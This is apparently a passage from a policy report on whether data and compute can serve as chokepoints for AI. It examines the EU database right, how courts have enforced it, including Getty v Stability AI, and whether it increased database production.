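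Chip controls also give their targets a reason to evade them, by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making do with weaker ones. Over time, a country without access may build its own supply chain, and the countries that imposed the controls would then lose their leverage.

The remaining concerns are about abuse. Reports on who is computing what could expose private or commercial information, and spies would want the regulator's records. Central control over compute could entrench powerful companies or help a government suppress dissent. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer devices and small clusters, review the rules at least once a year, and reserve the strictest controls for harms too large to compensate.

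Critics also question whether the model is the right thing to regulate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers now update some models almost weekly, and that several proposed thresholds would have missed early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in post-training. Ball would instead regulate frontier companies, including their research practices, internal procedures and models of every size.

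## The case for property rights in data, and the right the EU created

Advocates of chip controls and of data rules want governments to decide who may use an input to AI. Property rights would leave that decision to whoever compiled the data, who could refuse a developer or set a price. The usual argument for such rights is that people will collect less data if anyone may copy it for free, not that AI should be slowed. Lawyers and legislators fought over this argument in the 1990s, when the data in question was telephone directories, used-car valuations and scientific measurements. In 1996 the EU created a property right to encourage investment in databases.

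### Cheap copying and missing investment

The American company ProCD spent about $10 million compiling some 95 million residential and business listings from roughly 3,000 telephone directories and sold them on compact discs. One customer paid a small sum for the discs, extracted the listings and put them on the internet (Reichman and Samuelson 1997, *Intellectual Property Rights in Data?*).

ProCD paid about ten cents per listing up front, and each further copy cost almost nothing. If the company expected to sell 100,000 sets, it would need $100 from each buyer to recover the $10 million. A copier has no compilation cost to recover and could sell the same listings for a few dollars. ProCD would have to match that price or lose its customers, and a company that foresaw this would not compile the listings. Economists call this a market failure, because a product that people value goes unmade.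 An exclusive right prevents it by keeping copiers out while the compiler earns back its money.

Users pay for this protection. If a dataset costs $100, someone who would have paid $30 goes without, although data is non-rival and another copy would cost the seller almost nothing. The right therefore restricts access to existing data to encourage the collection of more. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much data compilers would have collected without the right.

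Compilers can also protect their data by contract. ProCD sued its customer and won in 1996, because an American appeals court enforced the licence that came with the discs. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a property right would also have bound anyone who downloaded the listings from the customer's website.

### Facts as raw material

ProCD had built its product from other companies' directories. If each of the 3,000 publishers had held an exclusive right in its listings, ProCD would have needed permission from all of them, and any publisher could have refused.

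Reichman and Samuelson agree that compilers need some protection, but think an exclusive right in the contents of databases goes much too far. Copyright protects an author's wording and leaves the facts free for the next author. Their main objection is that a right in the data itself makes no such distinction, so someone who wants to improve an existing dataset or combine it with another needs a licence, even if the new product doesn't compete with the old one. This would particularly hurt scientists, since basic researchers often cannot pay the market price for data. The International Council for Science similarly argued, in a paper on access to data, that any new database law should leave science and education no worse off than before (ICSU 1997).

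Some compilers also need little legal protection. According to Reichman and Samuelson, most commercial databases had a single supplier, probably because specialised markets were too small for a second company to recover its start-up costs. Such a supplier can already put its data behind a password, charge for every search and dictate terms to libraries, and an exclusive right would add to that power. They acknowledged that their evidence for single suppliers was anecdotal, but no legislature had commissioned an economic study of the database industry.

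A right can also reward databases that would exist anyway. Rural Telephone Service, a small company in northwest Kansas, published a directory every year because the state required it to. A property right could not have encouraged Rural to compile the list, only helped it keep others from using it. Much the same applies to scientific data that governments pay researchers to collect. Where the data would exist without the right, the right restricts the public's use of it without giving the public anything in return.

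Reichman and Samuelson proposed a liability rule, which is milder than a property rule. A property rule lets an owner refuse any use, while a liability rule lets others use the data on certain conditions and requires them to pay compensation if they break those conditions. Trade secret law works roughly this way. A competitor may take a product apart to learn how it was made, but may not bribe the maker's staff. The maker gets a head start in which to recover its costs, but no permanent power to keep competitors out. A liability rule for databases would have stopped ProCD's customer from immediately giving the listings away, while still letting other companies build on them for a fee.

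### Why the EU acted

The U.S. Supreme Court settled American law on copyright in compilations of facts in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Feist, a publisher, had copied listings from Rural's telephone directory, and Rural sued. Until then, some American courts had followed a doctrine known as "sweat of the brow", which gave a compiler copyright for hard work alone. The Court rejected the doctrine, holding that copyright requires originality and that an alphabetical list of names and numbers has none. Even when a compiler selects or arranges material in an original way, others remain free to copy the facts.

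The European Commission had already observed in 1987 that Europe lagged far behind the United States in producing databases, according to *Protection for databases* (Beunen, 2007), a history and analysis of the EU law. It also thought that differences between national laws were holding the industry back. Britain gave copyright to compilations that had taken enough labour or money, while most continental countries required originality. Scandinavian countries had a special rule that protected catalogues and tables for ten years. A company could therefore stop a copier in one member state but not in another.

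The comparison between countries seemed to favour strong protection. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) notes that Britain, with its low threshold for protection, appeared to have a significant advantage over other member states. By one estimate that Beunen cites, Britain had half of Europe's market for online database services in 1992. Reichman and Samuelson drew the opposite lesson from the United States, which dominated the world market without protecting the contents of databases. Neither comparison is conclusive, because both countries benefited from publishing in English, and the American industry had grown up while some courts still protected compilations for the labour, or "sweat of the brow", that went into them.

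At a Commission hearing in 1990, most of the interested parties wanted databases to be protected by copyright alone. Beunen explains that *Feist* convinced the Commission that copyright was not enough, because it showed how many valuable databases a test of originality would leave unprotected. The Commission's first proposal, in 1992, added a second right against "unfair extraction". It would have lasted ten years and covered only commercial copying from electronic databases. If a database was the only source of its material, the owner would have had to license it on fair terms.

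The final law was much stronger. At the European Parliament's request, the Commission lengthened the term to fifteen years in 1993. In 1995 the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, extended the right to paper databases and to non-commercial copying, and removed the compulsory licence. They also narrowed it by requiring a substantial investment and allowing a few exceptions. Reichman and Samuelson blame the change on closed-door lobbying by publishers. Beunen presumes lobbying mattered too, but adds that the EU's highest court had just forced British and Irish broadcasters to license their programme listings under competition law. That judgment, known as *Magill*, gave the Council a reason to think competition law could deal with monopolists.

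The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) argues for protecting databases because they take considerable money and effort to make, while others can copy them at a fraction of the cost. Its preamble predicts that investment in modern information systems "will not take place" in Europe without stable and uniform protection. That prediction can be tested against production figures, and the Commission's 2005 review found that the protection had no proven effect on the industry's growth.

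### What the right covers

The directive gives databases two kinds of protection. Copyright covers the way an author selects or arranges the contents, if that is the author's own intellectual creation. The new right covers the contents themselves and requires no originality. Lawyers call it the "sui generis" right (Latin for "of its own kind") or the database right.

Under the directive, a database is a collection of independent items arranged systematically or methodically and retrievable one by one. The items can be facts, texts, sounds or pictures, on paper or in a computer. A film does not qualify, because its scenes are parts of one work. The definition also excludes the software that runs a database.

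The right requires no registration, but the maker of a database must show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. Time and effort count as well as money. The directive sets no minimum, so courts decide case by case. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, which excludes a subcontractor who only enters the data.

The maker can then forbid others from extracting or re-utilising the whole database or a substantial part of it. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, permanently or temporarily. Re-utilisation means making them available to the public, for example by selling copies or posting them online. A court may judge whether a part is substantial by its quantity or its quality. Taking small parts is normally lawful, unless someone does it repeatedly and systematically in a way that conflicts with normal exploitation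 of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's legitimate interests.

The right lasts fifteen years from the first of January after the year in which the maker completed the database. If the maker publishes the database within that time, the fifteen years run from the first of January after the year of publication. If the maker makes a substantial new investment in changing or rechecking the contents, the resulting version gets its own term. Beunen notes that the new term also covers the unchanged entries in that version, so a maker who keeps updating a database can keep its core protected indefinitely. This does the most harm when nobody else can supply the same information.

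The exceptions are narrow. Lawful users may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract cannot remove that freedom. Member states may also let them extract a substantial part of a paper database for private purposes, or of any database to illustrate teaching or scientific research if they name the source and the purpose is not commercial. A third optional exception covers public security and legal proceedings. Reichman and Samuelson called the research exception "a kind of fool's gold" because, on their reading, it lets scientists use the data to illustrate a conclusion but not to reach one. In 2019 the EU added exceptions for text and data mining (automated analysis) of material to which the user has lawful access.

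The right covers only European database makers, unless the EU has concluded an agreement with a maker's country. An individual must be a national or habitual resident of a member state. A company must have been formed under a member state's law and have its registered office, head office or main place of business in the EU. If it has only its registered office there, it must also have a continuing link to a member state's economy. The preamble reserves agreements for countries that offer European databases comparable protection.

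### A directory under the directive

Suppose a Dutch company had compiled ProCD's directory, finishing the 95 million listings in June 2000 and publishing them in March 2001. The listings are independent of each other, the company has put them in order, and users can look them up individually, so the collection is a database. Alphabetical order is not an intellectual creation, so the company has no copyright in the database. But it spent $10 million obtaining and checking the entries, which gives it the database right until 1 January 2017. If it had never published the directory, the right would have ended a year earlier.

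A customer who looks up fifty plumbers has taken an insubstantial part of the database and needs no permission. Copying all the listings to a hard drive is extraction, and then posting them online is re-utilisation. A program that copies a million listings a night takes only about one percent of the directory each time, but would have all of it in 95 nights. The rule against systematic extraction is meant to stop this kind of copying.

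A rival may collect the same listings from independent sources, since the right does not cover the facts themselves. If the rival's directory looks suspiciously similar, the Dutch company has to prove copying. Beunen notes that publishers sometimes plant false entries for this purpose, because these would appear in a copy but not in an independent compilation. The canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues propose for hazardous documents work on the same principle.

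Suppose the company rechecks every listing and publishes a new edition in 2008. If this is a substantial new investment, the new edition is protected until 1 January 2024, including the listings that did not change. Protection for the 2001 edition still ends in 2017, but by then many of its numbers are out of date.

The Dutch company could face claims itself, because it took its listings from 3,000 existing directories. Any of their publishers could claim the right too, if it was European and had invested enough. A telephone company might fail the investment test, because it creates the numbers while running its network, and in 2004 the EU's highest court largely excluded databases that are by-products of another business. ProCD could not have used the right, because it was an American company.

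### The bills that failed in Congress

American publishers therefore had two reasons to want a similar law at home. It would replace the protection that *Feist* had removed, and it might qualify them for protection in Europe.

The first bill, H.R. 3531, was introduced in May 1996 and went further than the directive. It would have provided a renewable term of twenty-five years and control over uses of the data as well as copying. In a detailed analysis, Reichman and Samuelson found that the bill had no exceptions for research or education and allowed prison terms of up to five years for some first offences. Governments also discussed a worldwide database treaty that year, but the conference due to consider it postponed action.

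Later bills dropped the idea of property in data and targeted misappropriation, the harmful taking of someone else's collection. Supporters argued that the gap in protection after *Feist* discouraged investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Collections of Information Antipiracy Act*, which summarizes H.R. 2652, introduced in October 1997. Marybeth Peters, the head of the US Copyright Office, agreed that the law needed to restore incentives. In *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, she called for protection at about the level of sweat of the brow, with room for uses in the public interest, and argued that American science had done well under that doctrine for two centuries. This is a fair reply to predictions that protection would cripple research, although courts had applied the doctrine unevenly and H.R. 2652 was a new kind of law.

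The House of Representatives passed the proposal twice, the second time as part of a larger copyright bill, but Congress removed it before that bill became law. Trosow traces further attempts in later Congresses. The last, H.R. 3261, would have made people liable for commercially distributing a substantial part of a database that had taken substantial money or time to produce (Karl 2004). In March 2004 a House committee reported against it and approved a narrower bill on time-sensitive information. Neither became law, so the United States still had no equivalent of the EU's database right.

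### Licensing data for AI training

Publishers and authors who want AI developers to pay for training data make much the same argument as the database makers did. They bear the cost of reporting, writing and editing, and a crawler copies the result for almost nothing. If a chatbot then answers questions that used to bring them readers, they will have less money for new work. The objections to the database makers' argument also apply here. Training text is full of facts that later writers and researchers need, and people would have written much of it without the prospect of payment.

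The harm is harder to show than in ProCD's case. ProCD's customer offered the public the same listings, so anyone who used them had little reason to buy the discs. A model is trained on an archive but usually doesn't reproduce it, so the publisher's loss depends on how often the model's answers replace a visit or a subscription.

There are also far more owners. ProCD would have needed 3,000 permissions, whereas Common Crawl's archive for August 2026 drew on 40.2 million hosts. At one dollar per host, licences would cost about $40 million, compared with roughly $25 million for the computing in a training run on 15 trillion tokens, and the developer would still have to find all the owners. A small uniform fee could burden developers and produce hardly any additional data, because few people would write a new web page for a dollar. Payment makes more sense for collections that are expensive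 to produce and have a single owner, such as a newspaper's archive, because the incentive argument is strongest there and one negotiation is enough.

Whether licensing would also slow frontier AI depends on how owners use their right. An owner who wants income will sell to any developer who can pay, however capable or dangerous its models. The fees would then be hardest on universities and small companies, and licensing would limit the leading developers only if many owners refused to sell at any price.

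## How the EU database right was enforced

A database owner who wants to refuse an AI developer access, or charge for it, needs courts that will enforce the owner's rights. EU member states had to write the database right into national law by 1998, but their courts have decided few cases on it in the more than twenty-five years since. The European Commission's 2018 evaluation called the case law "peculiarly limited". By then, no later judgment had shaped the right as much as four rulings that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave on one day in November 2004.

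### Creating data and obtaining it

The best known of the four concerned horse racing. The British Horseracing Board governed the sport in Britain and had kept a computerised collection of racing information since 1964, at a cost of around £4 million a year, according to Swan Turton's *William Hill website infringed database right in race information*. The bookmaker William Hill was licensed to use the information only in its betting shops, according to 5RB's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd*. When William Hill began taking bets online, it listed the runners in each race on its website. The Board sued, and in 2001 it won the first British trial under the new right. William Hill appealed, and the Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

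Fixtures Marketing brought the other three cases. It sold foreign licences for the match lists of the top English and Scottish football leagues, about 2,000 matches a season. Betting companies in Finland, Sweden and Greece used the lists without a licence.

In its summary of the rulings, the Court of Justice of the European Communities (2004) explained that investment in "obtaining" data means the resources a maker spends on finding and collecting existing material. Money spent on producing the material does not count. When a football league decides that two teams will meet on a certain Saturday, it creates the fact that goes into its fixture list. Writing the fact down costs almost nothing more, and the league hardly needs to check it.

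The Board lost for the same reason. It spent its money on organising races, which meant choosing the date, the place and the horses. Its staff checked the identity of each horse's owner and jockey before accepting the entry, so the court treated these checks as part of creating the data. A company that creates its own data can still claim the right if it shows a separate, substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting it.

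William Hill had used a tiny part of the Board's database. That part could still have been substantial in quality, but the court measured quality by what the maker had invested in the part, not by its value to a bookmaker. The rule against systematic copying did not help the Board either, because William Hill could never have rebuilt the whole database by copying a little each day for every race. The Court of Appeal applied the ruling in July 2005 and decided for William Hill.

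Owners did gain confirmation that they can still forbid people to extract a database's contents after publishing it or letting others distribute it. William Hill had taken its information from newspapers and a subscription service, not from the Board. On this reasoning, a developer who finds a protected database in a web archive such as Common Crawl needs the owner's permission just as much as one who copies it from the owner's site.

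SCL's *ECJ Delivers Blow to Database Owners*, a commentary for technology lawyers, reported that the rulings surprised the information industry because they hurt organisations that earned licence fees from data their main business produced anyway. The European Commission thought the result sensible. Leagues kept publishing match lists without the right. A database created as a by-product is also usually the only source of its data, so an exclusive right in it could have created a monopoly.

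The 2004 rulings limit the right's usefulness as a chokepoint. A data holder has the most power over users when nobody else can supply the data, but the rulings mostly left such databases unprotected. The right remains strongest for publishers who collect facts from outside sources, and a determined developer could often collect the same facts again.

The boundary is hard to apply to data that someone records as it happens. An English court held in 2013 that Football Dataco had a right in live match data, because its staff watched games and noted the goals, passes and fouls. But German sports bodies told the Commission's researchers that they could not claim the right for similar data. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a motorway company claim it for toll records, reasoning that the cars were already on the road and the company had paid to record them. Many companies that run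 sensors could make the same argument.

### Search engines and scraped websites

In *Innoweb v Wegener*, the Court of Justice next had to decide how the right applies to websites that build a service on someone else's database. The Dutch company Wegener ran AutoTrack, a site with 190,000 to 200,000 used-car advertisements. About 40,000 of them appeared nowhere else, according to Virtanen (2014). Innoweb ran GasPedaal, a meta search engine. When a user searched for a make of car, GasPedaal forwarded the query in real time to the search engines of AutoTrack and its competitors, and showed the results in one merged list with links to the original advertisements.

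Innoweb's GasPedaal showed only a small part of AutoTrack's database in each answer. The court still ruled in December 2013 that Innoweb was re-utilising all or a substantial part of the database, because the public could search the whole of AutoTrack without visiting the site. AutoTrack risked losing the visitors who made its advertising valuable. Wolters Kluwer's *EU*, a commentary on the case, quotes the court's view that such a service comes close to "a parasitical competing product".

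The same logic might apply to a chatbot that answers a user's question by querying a protected site. But the court tied its ruling to a service that offered much the same search form as the original site, searched it in real time, and listed the results in a comparable order. A chatbot that reads a few results and writes a paragraph works differently, and the ruling does not settle whether it infringes.

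Ryanair's dispute with PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison company, tested what happens when the right does not protect a website's data. PR Aviation collected Ryanair's flight data automatically and charged customers a commission on bookings. The Dutch courts found that Ryanair had not made the kind of investment the right requires. Ryanair relied instead on its terms of use, which visitors accepted by ticking a box and which forbade automated collection for commercial purposes. PR Aviation replied that the directive prevents contracts from stopping lawful users from using small parts of a database.

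In 2015 the Court of Justice held that this freedom exists only where the directive protects the database. Ryanair could therefore impose any terms that national contract law allowed. The European Commission calls this a paradox, because an owner without the right may have tighter control than an owner who has it. That control depends on whether a country's courts treat website terms as binding. In 2016 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to enforce restrictions printed in the manual of an unprotected database. Such terms, like ProCD's licence, also cannot bind a company that gets the data from someone else.

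The third case, CV-Online Latvia v Melons, made the right harder to enforce. CV-Online ran a job advertisement site, and Melons ran a search engine that indexed several such sites and displayed each advertisement's job title, employer, place and date with a link to the original. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2021 that a service which copies and indexes a substantial part of a database both extracts and re-utilises it. But it held that the owner can forbid this only if it harms the owner's investment, meaning that it threatens the owner's chance of recouping that investment through the normal running of the database. National courts must also weigh the interests of users and competitors.

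Since 2021, an owner has had to show economic harm as well as copying. This is manageable against a rival that draws away visitors, but harder against an AI developer, who may copy a database once and release a model that competes with it only slightly or not at all.

### Differences between national courts

The Court of Justice interprets the directive, but national judges decide individual disputes, and they have set very different standards. The European Commission found that Germany's highest civil court had accepted an investment of €4,000 as substantial. A court in Rome accepted the work of entering 4,000 records and revising them into a consistent form. French and German courts have protected telephone directories, and Greece's Supreme Court has protected a map. In practice, owners in several countries need only show that their spending was not trivial.

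Database owners find it harder to show that someone took a substantial part. Courts that measured this by quantity required between 20 and 50 percent of the database. Someone who copied 30 million of the 95 million listings in the imaginary Dutch directory, or about 32 percent, would infringe in a country that required 20 percent but not in one that required 50 percent.

The parties can dispute the total against which the copied portion is measured. The Court of Justice held in Apis-Hristovich v Lakorda (2009), a case between two Bulgarian legal publishers, that a section of a larger database can be used as the total if the section would qualify as a database in its own right. An owner could therefore claim that a copier took all of the Amsterdam listings rather than one percent of the national directory. If a database changes daily, as a traffic feed does, a court may be unable to establish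 how large it was when the copying took place.

Courts also disagreed about scraping. After Innoweb, owners could expect to win against a specialised meta search engine, but the Commission noted that judgments in Germany and Spain diverged. Users complained that they could not tell in advance what was lawful, and one called this "a chilling effect". An AI developer that collects data in every member state would face the same uncertainty in each.

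### How owners used the right

Owners seldom built their business on the database right. Experts told the European Commission's researchers that licences generally did not mention it, and the Commission concluded that owners mostly turned to it after a dispute had begun. Owners used passwords and contracts to control access day to day. In the researchers' survey, 24 database makers relied highly or moderately on technical barriers, 18 on contracts and 17 on the database right. The numbers are small and the respondents were self-selected, but the ranking fits the scarcity of court cases.

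Owners did see a use for the right against people they had no contract with, such as those who scraped their sites. Publishers valued this most. Nearly 80 percent of publishers who answered the Commission's consultation disagreed that contract law gave them more certainty than the database right. Some owners also used licences to give the right up. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, which let people share their work freely, includes a waiver of the right.

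At a workshop for the evaluation, participants complained that it was costly to prove copying once the copier had reformatted their data or merged it with other data. The Court of Justice gave owners some help in the Bulgarian case, where it accepted that if technical features of one database turn up in another, a judge may treat them as evidence of copying unless there is another explanation. Shared errors and planted entries can be evidence in the same way. All of these methods depend on the owner being able to examine the suspected copy.

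### Proving that a model learned from a database

A developer who trains a model on a database never publishes the copy. The developer extracts the data on private servers, strips out the formatting, mixes the rest into trillions of tokens from other sources, and may then delete the copied files. Database owners complained about the same kind of reformatting and merging on a far smaller scale.

The finished model also provides little evidence of what it was trained on. Suppose the Dutch company had planted 1,000 false listings in its directory. A rival that copied the directory and put it online would publish all of them, however it rearranged the page. A model trained on the directory would probably reproduce few or none, because models mainly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. If the model gave a plumber's correct telephone number, that would prove little, because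 the number may also be on the plumber's own website.

An owner who proves that a developer used some of the data must also show how much. Under the national standards, taking 15 percent of a database might be lawful while taking 50 percent would not be. To establish the amount, the owner would need the developer's records and would have to persuade a court to order the developer to hand them over. Hausenloy and colleagues propose dataset reports that would help, although they designed them for safety regulators.

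### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English case shows how these difficulties combine. Britain kept the database right in its own law when it left the EU. In January 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for infringing its copyright, database right and trade marks. Getty alleged that Stability had used about 12 million of its photographs, videos and illustrations to train the first version, according to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. It was among the first intellectual property claims against an AI developer to reach trial, as Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims* notes. (Bird & Bird acted for Stability.)

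Stability argued against the database claim that Getty had not invested enough in its image library, that Getty's companies did not qualify as owners, and that all training had taken place outside Britain. The court never ruled on the first two points. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty conceded shortly before closing arguments that it had no evidence of training in Britain, and dropped that claim. It also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The database claim depended on both, so Getty abandoned it too.

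CMS reports that in January 2026 the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, formally dismissed Getty's abandoned claims rather than letting Getty withdraw them, because Stability had fought them until closing submissions. Getty took its remaining copyright argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. That appeal cannot show whether the database right covers training.

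The judgment does contain evidence about how such a claim might have gone. Stability admitted that about 12.3 million Getty items appeared in LAION 2B-en, a public collection of captioned web images that it drew on. Getty's websites hold hundreds of millions of items. Even if the total were only 200 million, those 12.3 million would be about 6 percent of it, far below the 20 percent that the most generous national courts have required. Getty would have had to argue that it had invested unusually heavily in those pictures, or that they formed a separate database within its library.

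Getty could not establish how many of the pictures Stability had used. Stability had filtered its data, and the High Court of Justice noted that a picture's presence in the original collection did not prove that the model had been trained on it. Getty estimated the number only as "millions". The judge gave little weight to the witness statement behind Getty's figures and declined to make a finding on the number.

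Getty had an advantage over most database owners because it prints a watermark across the preview pictures on its websites. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated images with a recognisable imitation of that watermark. The watermark worked much like a planted entry, and Getty used it to win a narrow victory on trade marks. But Getty could not use it to show the scale of the copying, because it offered no evidence of how the number of watermarked pictures in the training data related to the number the model generated.

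The place of training did the most damage to Getty's claim, and it would do the same to almost any European owner's claim against an American developer, because the copying happens where the servers are. The judge observed that Getty might still have a case in the country where Stability trained the model, but the United States has no database right. The EU had proposed a worldwide database treaty that might have closed this gap. Governments put it off in 1996, and years of further discussion produced nothing, as Sganga recounts in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*.

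An owner could try to sue over a model's answers instead. The Court of Justice held in Football Dataco v Sportradar (2012) that a company that sends database contents from a server abroad re-utilises them in the country whose public it targets. A foreign chatbot that gave European users a substantial part of a European database could fall within this rule. A chatbot that gives each user a few facts probably would not, unless a court extended the reasoning of Innoweb to chatbots.

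The parenting forum Mumsnet has also begun legal action in Britain against OpenAI over the scraping of its site, according to TechRadar's *Mom's website ready to put OpenAI in a time-out*. A forum could argue that it obtains its contents rather than creating them, since its members write the posts, and so avoid the problem that defeated the Horseracing Board. No court is known to have ruled, in Mumsnet's dispute or any other, that an AI developer infringed the database right.

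### Newer limits on the right

The EU was narrowing the right while owners were trying to apply it to new technology. The Data Act, a regulation that has applied since September 2025, gives people and businesses access to data generated by their connected products, such as cars, farm machinery and factory equipment. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by these products. A manufacturer can therefore no longer use the argument that succeeded in the German toll case to keep a customer's machine data to itself. It can still restrict access through contracts and secrecy, within the Act's limits.

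Public bodies also lost much of their ability to use the right. The European Commission had found authorities using it to withhold census, map and traffic data. A French local authority used it to refuse records to a genealogy website, until France's highest administrative court ruled in 2017 that the right could not override the duty to let others re-use public information. The EU wrote the same principle into its Open Data Directive in 2019. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would move the open-data rules into the Data Act but not repeal the database right.

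For AI developers, the most important limits on the right are the text and data mining exceptions of 2019, which let a developer with lawful access extract a whole database. Research organisations may do so even if the owner objects. Commercial developers may do so unless the owner has expressly opted out. For online material, the opt-out must normally be machine-readable. The exceptions cover extraction but not re-utilisation, so a developer may not republish the database. An owner who has not opted out therefore has little basis for using the right against a commercial developer who mines the database for training, even if the owner can fully prove the copying.

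## Whether the EU database right changed database production

The EU created the database right so that companies would build more databases. Owners seldom went to court, but the right could still have had this effect, because fear of a lawsuit may deter rivals from copying, and investors can count on that. The European Commission checked in 2005 and again in 2018 whether production had risen.

Both evaluations rely on the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue with figures going back to the 1970s. It was the largest of its kind, according to Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*, a summary of the first evaluation. The Commission needed a catalogue because database rights, unlike patents, are not registered. A database maker acquires the right simply by investing enough, so nobody knows how many protected databases there are.

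### The directory's figures

The directory listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998, the year by which member states had to adopt the right. The number rose to 4,085 in 2001 and fell to 3,095 in 2004. *Unproven Economic Impact of the Sui Generis Right on Database Protection* (2005), a post on a Harvard blog, quotes the Commission's conclusion that the right had "no proven impact" on database production, which had returned to its level before the directive.

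The United States, which has no database right, widened its lead over Europe after the directive. It had nearly two databases for every European one in 1996 and three in 2004, according to a passage of the 2005 evaluation quoted in *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The European Commission's 2018 evaluation shows that the gap widened between 2002 and 2004, when Europe's share fell from 33 to 24 percent and the American share rose from 62 to 72 percent. The ratio in 2002 was still just under two to one, so Europe had kept pace for the first six years after the directive.

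For the second evaluation, a contractor extended the figures to 2013. Listings from the fifteen pre-2004 EU members rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, then fell from 2011 to 2013. By 2013 the gap between European and American listings had stopped widening but had not closed. The directory contained 4,684 European databases and 14,604 American ones, a ratio of about 3.1 to one. Since 2004, European listings had grown by about 51 percent and American listings by roughly 57 percent, if the 2004 ratio was exactly three to one.

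In 2005 the Commission noted that the first fall began just as most of the fifteen countries had adopted the right, and wrote that the right appeared to have had the opposite of its intended effect. In 2018 it attributed the rise after 2004 to publishers putting traditional databases online, and interpreted the same figures as showing that the directive had neither closed the gap nor made it worse. It gave no cause for the fall after 2011.

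Timing alone is weak evidence that the right caused the fall after 2001. By the same reasoning, the court rulings of November 2004, which took the right away from many databases, caused the rise that followed. That is hard to believe, since losing protection gives nobody a reason to build a database.

The figures also come from two counts. Those up to 2004 are from the first evaluation, and the contractor took the later ones from the directory's 30th to 36th editions. The European figures rise most sharply at the switch from one count to the other, so part of that rise would be artificial if the counts used different methods. The comparison with the United States has no data for 2005 to 2007.

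1998 is also an unreliable baseline. The EU adopted the directive in March 1996, so companies had two years to prepare, and some may have begun investing early. If they did, the figure of 3,092 already includes some of the right's effect, and the Commission was wrong to treat it as the level before the directive.

### What a listing measures

The directive was meant to encourage investment, which a count of listings measures poorly. Each database counts once, whether it holds 4,000 records or 95 million, so ProCD's $10 million telephone directory would have counted as one. The count falls if a publisher merges two databases, even though all the data still exists, and rises if the publisher splits one into regional editions.

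The directory also covers only part of the data that companies hold. The Commission argued that this coverage matches the scope of the right, because the directory mostly lists products of companies that collect outside data to sell, and the 2004 rulings left those companies protected. The match was worse before the rulings, because football leagues and other businesses that produce their own data could believe they had the right too.

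The Commission and its contractor looked for better statistics and asked the industry to suggest some, but nobody could. Without figures on spending or a list of databases with their owners and dates, researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the right from other influences on the industry.

### The spurt after 1998

The most favourable evidence comes from a study that Stephen Maurer, an American lawyer, did in 2001 for Industry Canada, a government department. Canada was then considering whether to adopt a similar right. *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001), presented at a meeting at the US State Department, reports that Maurer used the Gale directory to follow 1,164 database providers from 1993 to 2001. The providers were from Britain, France and Germany, which adopted the right, and from the United States and Canada, which did not. Maurer also interviewed lawyers,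 officials, academics and executives.

Maurer found a one-time increase in database production and in the number of new firms entering the industry. By 1999 growth had returned to its earlier rate. The increase appeared in all three European countries after their laws changed, but there was no similar increase in the United States.

The incentive argument predicts a single boost. Suppose a country has 1,000 databases, its industry grows by 5 percent a year, and a new right makes another 200 databases worth building. Companies build those 200 within a year or two, and the total then grows at 5 percent again from a higher level. A return to the old growth rate therefore doesn't show that the right stopped working. The better test is whether the higher level lasted, and the Commission's counts suggest that it didn't, since the directory listed only three more EU databases in 2004 than in 1998.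 Maurer's data ended before the count fell.

The British spurt is harder to explain. The directive ended Britain's copyright in compilations that had taken only labour or money to make. According to Copyright Evidence, the EU designed the new right partly to protect databases that would otherwise have lost protection. British companies therefore exchanged one kind of protection for another. If their output jumped as well, something other than stronger protection may have caused at least part of the increase. Publicity about the new law could have drawn companies into the market, or publishers could have moved onto the internet at about the same time.

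British companies made up a large part of the European database industry, and the right barely increased their protection. Even if it was a strong incentive in countries that had offered no protection before, its effect on the EU total would have been diluted.

Maurer also reported that early court cases and interviews suggested the right made it harder to combine data from several sources and let dominant firms threaten competitors with lawsuits. Maurer advised Canada to wait until the results of Europe's experiment were clearer. The Commission's 2018 evaluation, drawing on many more years of experience, found no significant case in which the right had locked up data. The Commission thought the 2004 rulings might be one reason.

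### The United States as a control group

James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, compared the directive to a drug trial in which untreated patients do better than treated ones, but the drug companies want to keep selling the drug. CopyBuzz's *The Database Directive* (2017), an article from a campaign against broader copyright, quotes the comparison, which first appeared in the *Financial Times*.

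The comparison is good evidence against the directive's prediction about investment. American companies invested without any such right, even after the Supreme Court ended copyright for hard work alone in 1991, so the old protection cannot explain the growth that followed.

The comparison with the United States is weaker evidence of how much the right changed European production. Unlike randomly assigned groups in a medical trial, the two regions differed from the start. The United States had about twice as many databases as Europe before the right took effect, and American publishers could sell to a single large market in one language. If the internet raised American production faster than European production during the same years, Europe would have fallen further behind even without the right.

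The American group also had some protection. An American company could obtain the European right by making its databases through a subsidiary that operated in the EU. At home it could rely on contracts, which an American court had enforced for ProCD. The comparison is therefore between two systems of protection, only one of which included a property right.

Researchers could have run a better test inside Europe, because member states adopted the right at different times, the last of the fifteen by 2001. They could have compared production in a country before and after its own law with production over the same period in countries that had not yet adopted one. This would have removed the effect of anything that affected all the countries at once, such as the spread of the internet. The Commission's charts add the fifteen countries together, so they don't allow this comparison. Companies that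 invested before their country's law took effect would still have complicated the results.

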